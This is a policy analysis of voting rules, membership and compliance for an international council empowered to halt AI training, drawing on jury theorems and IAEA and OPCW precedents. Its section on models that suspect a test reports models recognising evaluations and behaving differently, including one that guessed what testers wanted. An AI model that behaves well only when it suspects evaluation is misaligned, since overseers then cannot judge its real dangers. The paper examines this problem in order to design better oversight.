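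Strategic voting does much less harm under a two-thirds rule. Members with reassuring results vote to halt about 18 per cent of the time, and the council halts training in 86 per cent of dangerous cases and 6 per cent of harmless ones. Strategic voting removes most of the caution that the higher threshold was meant to add. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, the probabilities of a missed danger and of a needless halt both fall towards zero as the group grows.

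People do vote this way, at least in a laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* put volunteers into groups of three or six, which needed either a majority or a unanimous vote for the equivalent of a conviction. Under unanimity, a large share voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted the individual votes better than the groups' verdicts.

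### Coughlan's defence of unanimity

In a 1997 working paper, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, published as an article in 2000, Peter Coughlan replied that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. Under general conditions, either feature can make honest voting an equilibrium again, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

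The possibility of a mistrial changes the calculation because one dissenting vote causes a mistrial whether the other jurors all want to convict or all want to acquit. A juror whose vote matters can therefore no longer assume that everyone else has seen evidence of guilt. A halt treaty could copy this by requiring unanimity both to halt training and to clear it, with new tests whenever the council reached neither decision. But 15 independent members who are each right 70 per cent of the time would all agree in only about one vote in 200. The council would keep ordering new tests, and the default would decide whether training continued in the meantime.

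Discussion before the vote can make the threshold irrelevant. If the 15 members held a trial vote and nine reported that their tests had found danger, everyone would know the balance of the evidence. Members who weighed missed dangers and needless halts equally would then all vote to halt, so they would do as well under unanimity as under a simple majority.

However, members need a reason to report their tests honestly. A state that would halt its own companies only if it were nearly certain of the danger might hide a worrying result, and a state hoping to slow a rival might exaggerate one. Coughlan's defence therefore fits a panel of scientists with similar aims better than a council of competing governments. Feddersen has doubts about juries too. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes him as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought.

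His own model also depends on members wanting the same thing. An American government is unlikely to vote to stop an American company against its own institute's advice just because it trusts 14 foreign institutes. In a divided council, the more likely problem under unanimity is that a state will vote no whatever the evidence.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Council members' mistakes would probably be correlated, because they would read the same technical report and their institutes would use similar methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot does not solve this, since people who never influence each other can still be misled by the same evidence.

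Suppose the members judge independently half the time, as before, and all follow one shared test the other half. The test is right 70 per cent of the time, so each member is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. But a simple majority now catches only 82.5 per cent of real dangers, and it halts needlessly in 17.5 per cent of harmless cases instead of 5 per cent.

Raising the threshold barely reduces needless halts, because when the shared test gives a false alarm, every member votes to halt and the vote passes at any threshold. A two-thirds rule catches 71 per cent of dangers and halts training needlessly in 15 per cent of harmless cases. A unanimity rule causes needless halts just as often but catches only 35 per cent of dangers.

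A unanimous vote would also be weak evidence of danger. In this example, a vote of 15 to none is only about 2.3 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, because unanimity almost always means that everyone followed the one test. A vote of ten to five is 69 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, because a split means that the members judged for themselves. A treaty that treated unanimity as the strongest proof of danger could be relying on a single test result.

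The jury theorem requires members' errors to be independent and each member to be right more often than wrong. Among cases with the same shared evidence, the remaining errors may well be independent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and members are wrong more often than right. If a deceptive test leaves each member with a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote of 15 members has only a 21 per cent chance, which is worse than any one member deciding alone.

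Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the independence assumption with weaker ones and proved that large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible however large they become. In the example above, even a council with an unlimited number of members would catch only 85 per cent of dangers, 2.5 points more than the council of 15. If the 15 instead had a shared test that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would catch 92.5 per cent, so spending money on better tests would help more than adding seats.

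### Models that suspect a test

An AI system that behaves differently when it suspects a test could mislead every member at once. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. If the model recognised other institutes' tests as easily, seven institutes could test it separately and their results would still not be independent.

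Suppose that one dangerous model in five behaves well in every test. Under a simple majority, the 15 members would then catch at most about 76 per cent of dangerous models instead of 95 per cent, even if their judgements were otherwise independent. Lowering the threshold could not raise detection above roughly 80 per cent unless some members voted to halt despite reassuring test results.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Such bad behaviour could cause a needless halt.

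A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, and the evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling robots in simulated hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others, and two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid and poured it.

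*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others which found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The jury theorem does not account for such abstentions. If a halt needs a fixed number of votes, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against it, so doubt about the tests would make missed dangers more common.

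Anthropic reported that 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

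### How often experts agree

The 70 per cent in these examples is an assumption. Nobody has measured how often experts are right about loss of control, but there is some evidence of how often they agree on a related question. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored research proposals written by an AI model. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

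At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, strongly confident judgments matched those of researchers outside the pair 68 per cent of the time. For the final set of 92 comparisons, which also required a clear gap between the two scores, estimated agreement was 77 per cent. A stricter method gave 83 per cent but covered only 50 of the comparisons.

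Discussion alone did not produce this improvement. Across all levels of confidence, Baig and colleagues found 49 per cent agreement after discussion, slightly below the starting figure. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and 21 per cent from different views of what makes research valuable. Members of a technical body could easily disagree over a halt because they expect different behaviour from an AI, and more time to read the test report would not resolve this.

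Two independent experts who are each right with probability *p* agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², since they may both be right or both be wrong. Experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree only 58 per cent of the time, so low agreement does not by itself prove that experts are guessing. Agreement of 77 per cent would imply that each expert is right about 87 per cent of the time, and a majority of 15 such experts would almost never miss a danger.

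But the members who followed one shared test half the time would agree with each other 79 per cent of the time and be right only 70 per cent of the time. Their council would miss more than a sixth of real dangers. An agreement rate in the high seventies fits either group, so negotiators cannot use it to work out which one they have. The study also had only ten researchers, and choosing between research proposals differs from deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

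### Data that would settle the question

Negotiators would need to know how often each institute misses a danger, how often it raises a false alarm, and how often several institutes are wrong about the same model. Blind trials could measure all three. Researchers already build models with known flaws to study them. An organiser could give several institutes a mix of these models and harmless ones, without revealing which were which, and collect each institute's verdict before it saw the others'.

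The trials would have to be large. An institute that judged 14 of 20 models correctly could have a true accuracy between about 46 and 88 per cent, so the result would not show that it did better than chance. With a few hundred models, the organiser could distinguish 70 per cent accuracy from 80 per cent and see whether institutes tended to misjudge the same models. If they did, a treaty requiring them to use different testing methods would help more than raising the voting threshold.

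Researchers would also have to measure how models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. Institutes could adjust frontier models in the same way and compare the results with those of ordinary tests, but only if developers gave them access to the models' inner workings.

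Even a perfect trial would measure only the institutes, but governments cast the council's votes. Each institute could therefore publish its finding before its government voted. After several votes, even on minor questions such as adjusting a compute limit, other states could see which governments followed their experts and which voted the same way whatever the experts found.

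## Whether outvoted powers comply with majority findings

Even a correct decision to halt training achieves nothing if the state concerned keeps training. Supporters of majority voting think a decision has force even when a great power objects, while supporters of a veto expect that power to ignore it or leave the treaty.

No international body has voted on halting AI training, but the bodies that police nuclear and chemical weapons have repeatedly outvoted Russia and China. The 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides most questions by a simple majority. The conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which includes all 193 members, needs two-thirds. Neither body counts abstentions when calculating the majority. The table compares their votes with a Security Council motion that Russia vetoed twice.

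| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Share of yes and no votes in favour | Share of all members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, September 2005: Iran in breach | 22–1–12 | 96% | 63% |
| IAEA, February 2006: report Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | 90% | 77% |
| IAEA, June 2025: Iran in breach | 19–3–11 | 86% | 54% |
| IAEA, November 2025: Iran must admit inspectors | 19–3–12 | 86% | 54% |
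| IAEA, September 2026: report Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | 88% | 66% |
| OPCW, June 2018: identify attackers | 82–24–26 | 77% | 42% |
| OPCW, April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87–15–34 | 85% | 45% |
| Security Council, October and November 2017: renew the Syria inquiry (vetoed) | 11–2–2 | 85% | 73% |

The vetoed motion had the support of a larger share of members than all but one of the motions that passed. Abstentions also mattered, because only the vote of February 2006 would have succeeded if the IAEA and the OPCW had required two-thirds of all their members.

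### Iran's response to the nuclear board

In September 2005 the IAEA board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Kerr reports in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* that Venezuela cast the only vote against, while Russia and China abstained. The sponsors could have won with a bare majority but bargained for a broad one. Britain, France and Germany gave up a draft that would have referred Iran to the Security Council at once. They also dropped a deadline for the next report because they feared losing votes. The agency had first reported Iran's secret nuclear work more than two years earlier, so majority voting had not produced a quick decision.

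Iran threatened to end its voluntary cooperation. One official suggested that it might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but another soon said that it would stay. In February 2006 the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, this time with Russia and China in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. A day later Iran confirmed that it had stopped allowing snap inspections and ended its pause in uranium enrichment, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Confirms End Of Voluntary Cooperation With IAEA* (2006).

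In December 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed limited sanctions. Iran was still enriching in February 2007 (UN News, *Iran continues nuclear enrichment in breach of Security Council call, UN reports*, 2007). The order is a close precedent for a decision to halt AI training, because it told a state to stop technical work it claimed a right to do. Russia and China both voted for the order, so requiring great-power consent would not have changed the outcome. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal, after years of sanctions.

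Later votes did not bring Iran into compliance either. Iran raised its enrichment after the IAEA board censured it by 26 votes to two in November 2022, and the board censured it again in June 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. On 12 June 2025 the board formally found Iran non-compliant for the second time. SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) lists China, Russia and Burkina Faso as voting against. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that Iran immediately announced a new enrichment facility.

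Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks, so nobody can tell how it would have responded to the vote alone. A government facing a halt determination might still fear that force would follow, whether or not the vote influenced Israel's decision.

In November 2025 the IAEA board demanded full access for inspectors. Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, but Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. It is often hard to tell from the Iranian record whether a vote changed Iran's behaviour, because a government can blame a vote for something it already intended to do.

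The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council again in September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely because Russia and China opposed the decision. Iran offered to accept inspections, but only as part of a broader diplomatic agreement. In November its parliament was debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

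The reports of 2006 and 2026 came from the same board under the same rule, with three votes against each time. In both years a majority was enough to establish the breach, but acting on it required the support of the great powers. The 2006 report led to sanctions because Russia and China supported it. Without their support, the 2026 report will probably lead to nothing.

### Syria and the inquiry that changed institutions

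In August 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia supported it at first but turned against it after the investigators blamed Russia's ally, the Syrian government, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* recounts.

Russia first vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism on 24 October 2017 (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). Eleven members voted to renew the inquiry, two more than required, and only Bolivia joined Russia in voting against. Russia vetoed another American draft on 16 November (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*). An attempt to extend the mandate by 30 days failed on 17 November, and the mandate expired that night.

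Seven months later the OPCW's members gave the organisation's own staff the job of identifying attackers in Syria. McLeish reports in *Chemical weapons* that Russia called this a usurpation of the Security Council's powers, arguing that assigning blame was part of coercing states, which only the Council could do. India and South Africa also voted against, so the opposition went well beyond Russia's closest allies. But Russia had no veto at the OPCW, and the investigation resumed there.

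If one power vetoed a halt determination in a halt treaty's council, the AI safety institutes could still publish their own majority finding, unless the treaty gave the council control over what they published. Developers would be free to ignore the finding, but investors, courts and other governments would know about it.

Russia stayed in the OPCW. In the days after the vote, The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported that Russia's envoy was questioning the organisation's future. The opponents then tried to block the funding. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 27 to five, with eight abstentions, in favour of a budget that included the new work. The budget failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all 41 Council members, which is 28. The five opponents were able to block it because other members abstained or stayed away.

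The full conference passed the budget the following month by 99 votes to 27, after defeating amendments from Russia and Iran. It also rejected a proposal by Russia and China for a working group to review how the decision would be carried out. Russia still takes part in the organisation, and OPCW (2026) lists it as an observer at an Executive Council meeting in March 2026. A halt treaty that set a stricter voting rule for its budget than for its findings would give outvoted states a similar way to obstruct those findings, and it might not have a second body that could pass the budget if the first did not.

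After the OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian government for gas attacks, members sought consensus on punishing it. Syria's allies prevented consensus, and members then voted (Syria Direct, *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*). In April 2021 they suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office, the first time the organisation had suspended a member's rights (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

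The suspension did not make President Assad's government comply. Syria complied only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets (Naharnet, 2026, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*), which confirmed the majority's finding that Syria was hiding weapons. Members restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

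Suspending voting rights would be an even weaker penalty in an AI treaty. A great power that had just been outvoted would lose a vote that had failed to protect it, and would then have one less reason to stay in the treaty.

### Findings against a great power itself

Russia and China lost the votes described above while protecting Iran or Syria, neither of which is a great power. Accepting defeat did not require Russia or China to close anything of their own. Votes against a great power's own conduct are much rarer, and very few were presented as binding on that power.

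Supporters of a veto predict that outvoted powers will refuse to comply or leave the institution, and one of the clearest examples dates from 1933. The Assembly of the League of Nations voted 42 to one to adopt a report rejecting Japan's position in Manchuria, the Chinese region it had occupied. Japan cast the vote against, announced a month later that it would leave the League, and held Manchuria until 1945.

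Russia has behaved differently in technical bodies. In September 2022 the IAEA board voted 26 to two to call on Russia to stop its actions at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russia kept its forces at the plant and remained a member of the agency. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had breached its obligations in the shooting-down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the finding, which was a formal ruling on a legal dispute and therefore closer to a halt determination than most votes against great powers are.

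These cases are too few and too different to estimate a compliance rate. None involved an order to stop a valuable industry. Japan and Russia were also fighting wars of conquest, and a government might give up a training run more readily than territory.

### Taking a blocked question to the General Assembly

The older of the UN's two procedures for responding to a veto is the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1950, during the Korean War. If a veto prevents the Security Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including force if there has been an act of aggression. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no permanent member can veto the call. The Assembly's recommendations need two-thirds of those voting and do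 not bind states.

The General Assembly used the procedure in two crises in the autumn of 1956. After Britain and France vetoed Security Council action over the invasion of Egypt, the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to five and created a UN force to supervise it. British and French troops left before the end of the year. The Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, by 50 votes to eight, but the Soviet army stayed and crushed the uprising.

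Britain complied because it needed American support for the pound, which the United States withheld until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Suez. The United States had no comparable hold over the Soviet Union, which kept its troops in Hungary. In a dispute over an AI halt, neither the United States nor China would have a stronger ally that could force it to give way, so Hungary is probably a better guide than Suez to whether they would comply.

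The Assembly used the procedure again after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 2 March 2022 it demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to five, with 35 abstentions, but Russia continued the war. In April the same emergency session suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24. Russia then announced that it was leaving that council altogether, but it stayed in the UN, where it has a veto.

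Later that month the Assembly adopted a milder rule, proposed by Liechtenstein. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must meet within ten working days to debate the situation, unless an emergency session is already dealing with it. The member is expected to explain its veto, which remains in force.

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The General Assembly held its debate on the veto, but the panel still closed. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. They restored some of the panel's work, as the OPCW's members had done for Syria, but without the Security Council's authority.

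A halt treaty could require similar explanations with little added burden. A government that vetoed a halt might have to respond publicly to the technical body's evidence within a few days. That would embarrass a government with a weak case, but training would continue in the meantime.

### What researchers have found across many organisations

Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton examined the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations in *Balancing Design Objectives* (2015). They found that unanimity and majority voting are both common, while weighted voting is rare outside financial institutions. They argue that governments trade control and compliance, which unanimity favours, against the ability to act quickly, which majority voting favours.

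States outvote each other less often than written voting rules allow. Fiona Hayes-Renshaw, Wim van Aken and Helen Wallace (2006) found that ministers in the EU's Council reached about three-quarters or more of their decisions by consensus even when a qualified majority would have been enough. The possibility of a vote still matters, because a minority that expects to lose has reason to settle.

The evidence on speed favours majority voting. Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000) found that EU proposals became law faster when they needed a qualified majority rather than unanimity. Thomas Sommerer and colleagues (2022) studied 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011 and linked majority rules to greater output, partly in combination with other features of an organisation's design. Both studies concern ordinary business, however. A halt might have to begin within weeks, but the IAEA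 board took 15 months to move from its 2025 finding on Iran to a report to the Security Council.

Whether majority voting weakens compliance is less clear. If it did, EU governments that had opposed a law would often fail to carry it out. Gerda Falkner and colleagues (2004) looked for this "opposition through the backdoor" in the history of six EU labour laws. They found some instances, but more of the failures had other causes, such as slow administrations and misunderstandings of the text. The United States and China, however, would have neither a common court that could fine them, as EU members do, nor the EU members' practice of trading losses on one law for gains on another.

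Outvoted states also rarely leave. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) counted only about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. This is encouraging for majority voting, but most of those organisations never asked a member to give up anything as valuable as frontier AI.

The main problem with all of this evidence is that states choose which bodies may outvote them, and they accept majority rule where they expect to lose little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The great powers could tolerate a simple majority on the IAEA board partly because only the Security Council, where they have vetoes, can impose sanctions based on the board's findings. A good record of compliance in such bodies is therefore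 weak evidence of how states would behave under a treaty in which the finding itself stops training.

Selection can also make majority findings look less effective than they are. Bodies such as the IAEA board usually vote only after consensus has failed, so the recorded votes overrepresent states that had already decided to resist. A majority finding may have more influence on a government that is still undecided than it had on Iran, which defied the findings against it. We don't know which bias is larger.

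### A test with short pauses

Nobody has observed a case in which a great power voted against a binding, expensive order and then had to carry it out at home. A treaty could produce some evidence of whether outvoted powers would comply before anyone relied on it for a long halt. At first, the council might have the power to pause a single training run for a week, by majority vote, while the institutes repeated a worrying test. Inspectors would measure how much computing power the developer kept using and record whether its government delayed their visits, withheld money or gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty.

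Compliance with a week-long pause would reveal little about compliance with a year-long one, so the council would have to lengthen the pauses gradually. If outvoted governments complied for a week but not for three months, negotiators would have a rough idea of how long a pause could last before majority voting stopped working. They could then require the great powers' consent only for longer pauses. This would be similar to the result in Maggi and Morelli's model, where unanimity is the better rule for high-stakes decisions.

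It would take many votes to be confident that a great power will comply when outvoted. If it obeyed all of the first five orders it had opposed, its true rate of defiance in similar cases could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If it obeyed all of the first ten, the rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. A single refusal by the United States or China could also end the treaty, so ten such orders might never be issued.

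The inspectors should also take the same measurements during pauses that both powers supported, since a government can vote for a halt and then cheat. If they found as much secret training after unanimous votes as after divided ones, a veto would be blocking some halts without making the others more reliable.

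## Which states and experts should sit on the body

A government that loses a vote on a halt will look closely at who outvoted it. The United States might accept a finding from states that understand the technology and would also lose something by stopping, but reject the same finding from states with little AI industry. Those states could answer that they would suffer as much as anyone if people lost control of an AI system, and that they have less reason to deny the danger.

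The simplest rule is to name the members in the treaty, as MIRI's two drafts do for some or all of the seats, but a fixed list goes out of date. The September draft guarantees seats to Britain, France and Russia because they have been permanent members of the Security Council since 1945. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies supply essential parts of the AI chip industry, would have to seek election.

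### Seats for the most advanced states

A treaty can instead give seats to states that meet a test. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates each year the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. The Board now has 13 designated members. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms.

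The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the members most advanced in atomic energy technology, and a halt treaty could do the same for AI. The United States and China would qualify easily, and a newcomer could gain a seat without an amendment. Ranking states is also simpler than weighting their votes, because the size of the American lead would not matter. States would argue over the lower places. Britain's rank, for example, would depend partly on whether the work of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, counted as British.

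Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* that governments were arguing about the IAEA's test before the agency existed. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation", and Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority to prove it. In 1988 a working group tried six measures, including population, research capability and financial contributions, and reported the "futility" of relying on any one of them. Another group, set up in 1995, made progress on a list of criteria but could not agree how to weigh them.

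The outgoing Board has no formula to follow, so its members use their own judgement and help to choose their successors. Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Members of an AI council with the same power could keep out a newcomer whose vote they feared.

Adding seats can be very slow. An amendment adopted in 1999 to add eight seats to the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has still not taken effect. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members, and by 2025 only 68 of the necessary 120 had accepted it. By contrast, in 1984 the Board agreed without discussion to create a designated seat for China, which was joining the agency. A halt treaty could not wait decades to seat a new AI power, so its members would need a way to add one by vote, without national ratification.

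### Reserved seats in every region

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention spreads the seats for industrial states more evenly across regions. Each region chooses its own members of the Executive Council, and some of its seats normally go to the states in the region with the largest chemical industries, as determined by published data.

| Region | Seats | Seats normally for the largest chemical industries |
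|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Most decisions of substance need 28 votes, so any 14 members can block one. States with large chemical industries can therefore protect themselves if nearly all of them agree, but no single state can. On a 15-member AI council, the equivalent would be about six seats, the number needed to block a halt under a two-thirds rule. The leading AI states would probably insist on at least that many. During the IAEA's long argument over seats, Belgium warned that no reform stood a chance unless it preserved the "blocking third", according to Mayhew.

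Regional quotas for states with large industries suit chemicals better than AI. Every region has a chemical industry, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Under such quotas, three African states could hold seats reserved for large AI industries even if their companies relied mainly on foreign models. These states might still judge the danger well, but their seats would not reassure a government worried that outsiders would decide the future of its industry.

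Electing members by region also shuts out any state that no regional group will accept. Kazakhstan tried for more than 30 years to join a group at the IAEA, and the Far East group admitted it only after the 2025 General Conference. Twelve IAEA members still have no group. A halt treaty could avoid this by assigning each state to a region when it joins. The IAEA's 1999 amendment requires a list that assigns every member to a region, but members have never adopted one, and Arab states have resisted placing Israel in the Middle Eastern group.

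### Chip suppliers and Taiwan

The first IAEA Board set aside two seats for producers of uranium and other raw materials. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal were eligible, but none could hold a seat two years in a row. Belgium had argued that producers deserved seats by right because the agency could not exist without them. The present statute has no such seats, though it still counts production of raw materials when ranking states.

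A halt treaty could revive the idea for the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, and Japan, which supplies equipment and materials. These countries could help enforce a halt by cutting off supplies to a state that defied it, and they would be more willing to do so if they had taken part in the decision. They would not be neutral, because a long halt could reduce their companies' sales. If the three took turns in two seats, one would always lack a vote, and it might be the one whose cooperation mattered most.

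Taiwan makes most AI chips but could not take a seat in the usual way. It is not a member of the UN, and China, which claims the island, would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar declaration about the AI agreement and accept routine and challenge inspections.

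This workaround would give Taiwan duties without a vote. Article I of the same draft also allows only parties to own AI chips, or the means of making them, if these could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Read literally, the article would require Taiwan to give up its main industry because it is not a party, even though it could not join. The separate arrangement would therefore have to exempt Taiwan from this rule.

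Another model is the World Trade Organization, which admits customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, a few weeks after China. A halt treaty open to territories that make AI chips could give Taiwan a vote without recognising it as a state, though China might be less flexible about a security treaty than about trade. The treaty's staffing rules could also be a problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows only citizens of member states to serve as inspectors, and a similar clause could keep Taiwan's chip engineers out of the technical body.

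### States with no frontier developers

States without frontier developers may judge the evidence more fairly than states that have one, because they have no company to protect. But they still have interests at stake, since a halt could delay medicines their people need, and many depend on the United States or China for aid, loans or military protection.

Reserving a fixed number of voting seats for each region, as the IAEA now does, secures representation more reliably than giving states the right to stand for election. In 1961 the IAEA's General Conference approved extra seats to improve the representation of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but again failed to elect an African candidate at the same session. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without voting, which a few members called "second-class membership". Most of the world would have a similar status at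 best under MIRI's November draft.

### When a member must step aside

Most of the states that know the most about AI would also have the most at stake in the result. Courts deal with this problem by disqualifying judges who have a stake in a case. The best-known equivalent for states is Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain from voting.

The duty to abstain applies to votes on peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI of the Charter or through regional organisations under Article 52(3), but not to votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. A member can also avoid abstaining by arguing that the matter is a "situation" and not a dispute, or that it is not a party. The Charter does not specify who decides if other members disagree.

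States have rarely followed the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. Britain did so in 1947, when the Security Council recommended that it and Albania take their Corfu Channel dispute to the International Court of Justice. The last clear example usually cited is Argentina, which did not vote in 1960 on its complaint that Israel had abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Norway, then a member of the Council, argued that Russia should have abstained as a party, but the veto stood.

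Under Chapter VI the Council mostly makes recommendations, so a state that abstains usually gives up little. A halt determination would bind states and burden them heavily, so it is closer to the Chapter VII decisions on which the Charter lets parties to a dispute vote. Neither the IAEA's rules for its Board nor Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a general duty to abstain. Russia, for example, voted against the IAEA resolution on its own conduct at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

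If states hosting a frontier developer could not vote, the November draft's council of two would have no voting members. The effect on the September draft's council of 15 would depend on what counted as a frontier developer. If only the United States and China hosted one, 13 members could still vote. A broader definition might also exclude Britain and France, and perhaps Canada and South Korea if they held elected seats. Excluding all six would leave nine voting members, with Russia the only permanent member among them.

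Those nine could not act if the excluded members left the room, because the council needs ten members present. If the excluded members stayed and counted as present, five votes could halt training in the United States and China. Existing bodies would have similar trouble:

| Council | Members who step aside | Members left | Could the rest decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board (35) | 13 designated members | 22 | No, if the 13 leave the room, because 24 must be present |
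| Chemical weapons council (41) | 16 in industrial seats | 25 | No, because most substantive decisions need 28 votes |

A treaty with a duty to abstain would therefore have to count members who must abstain as present and calculate the majority from the other members' votes. Otherwise, abstaining would have the same effect as a veto.

Even then, the great powers would be unlikely to let a handful of other states stop their training for a year. They might accept having to sit out a vote on a short pause in a single training run. The country hosting the run and the country that asked for the pause would both sit out, as the accused and the accuser must when the chemical weapons council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection. All members would vote on a longer halt covering a whole class of training. The host countries would all have a stake in that decision, but their interests would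 partly conflict because each would want the others to stop.

### Experts who vote, advise or certify facts

Experts would have the most power if they cast the votes themselves, as the institutes effectively would under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal. They would have less if they advised someone who could overrule them, as the WHO's emergency committee does. Or experts could only certify facts, for example that a training run had passed a certain size or that a model had tried to copy itself in four tests out of 100, and states would then decide whether to halt training.

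The third option gives experts more or less power depending on how the treaty defines the trigger for a halt. If any attempt by a model to copy itself requires a halt, experts who certify that one has occurred in effect order the halt. If the trigger is "unacceptable risk", states can accept all of the experts' findings and still decide against a halt.

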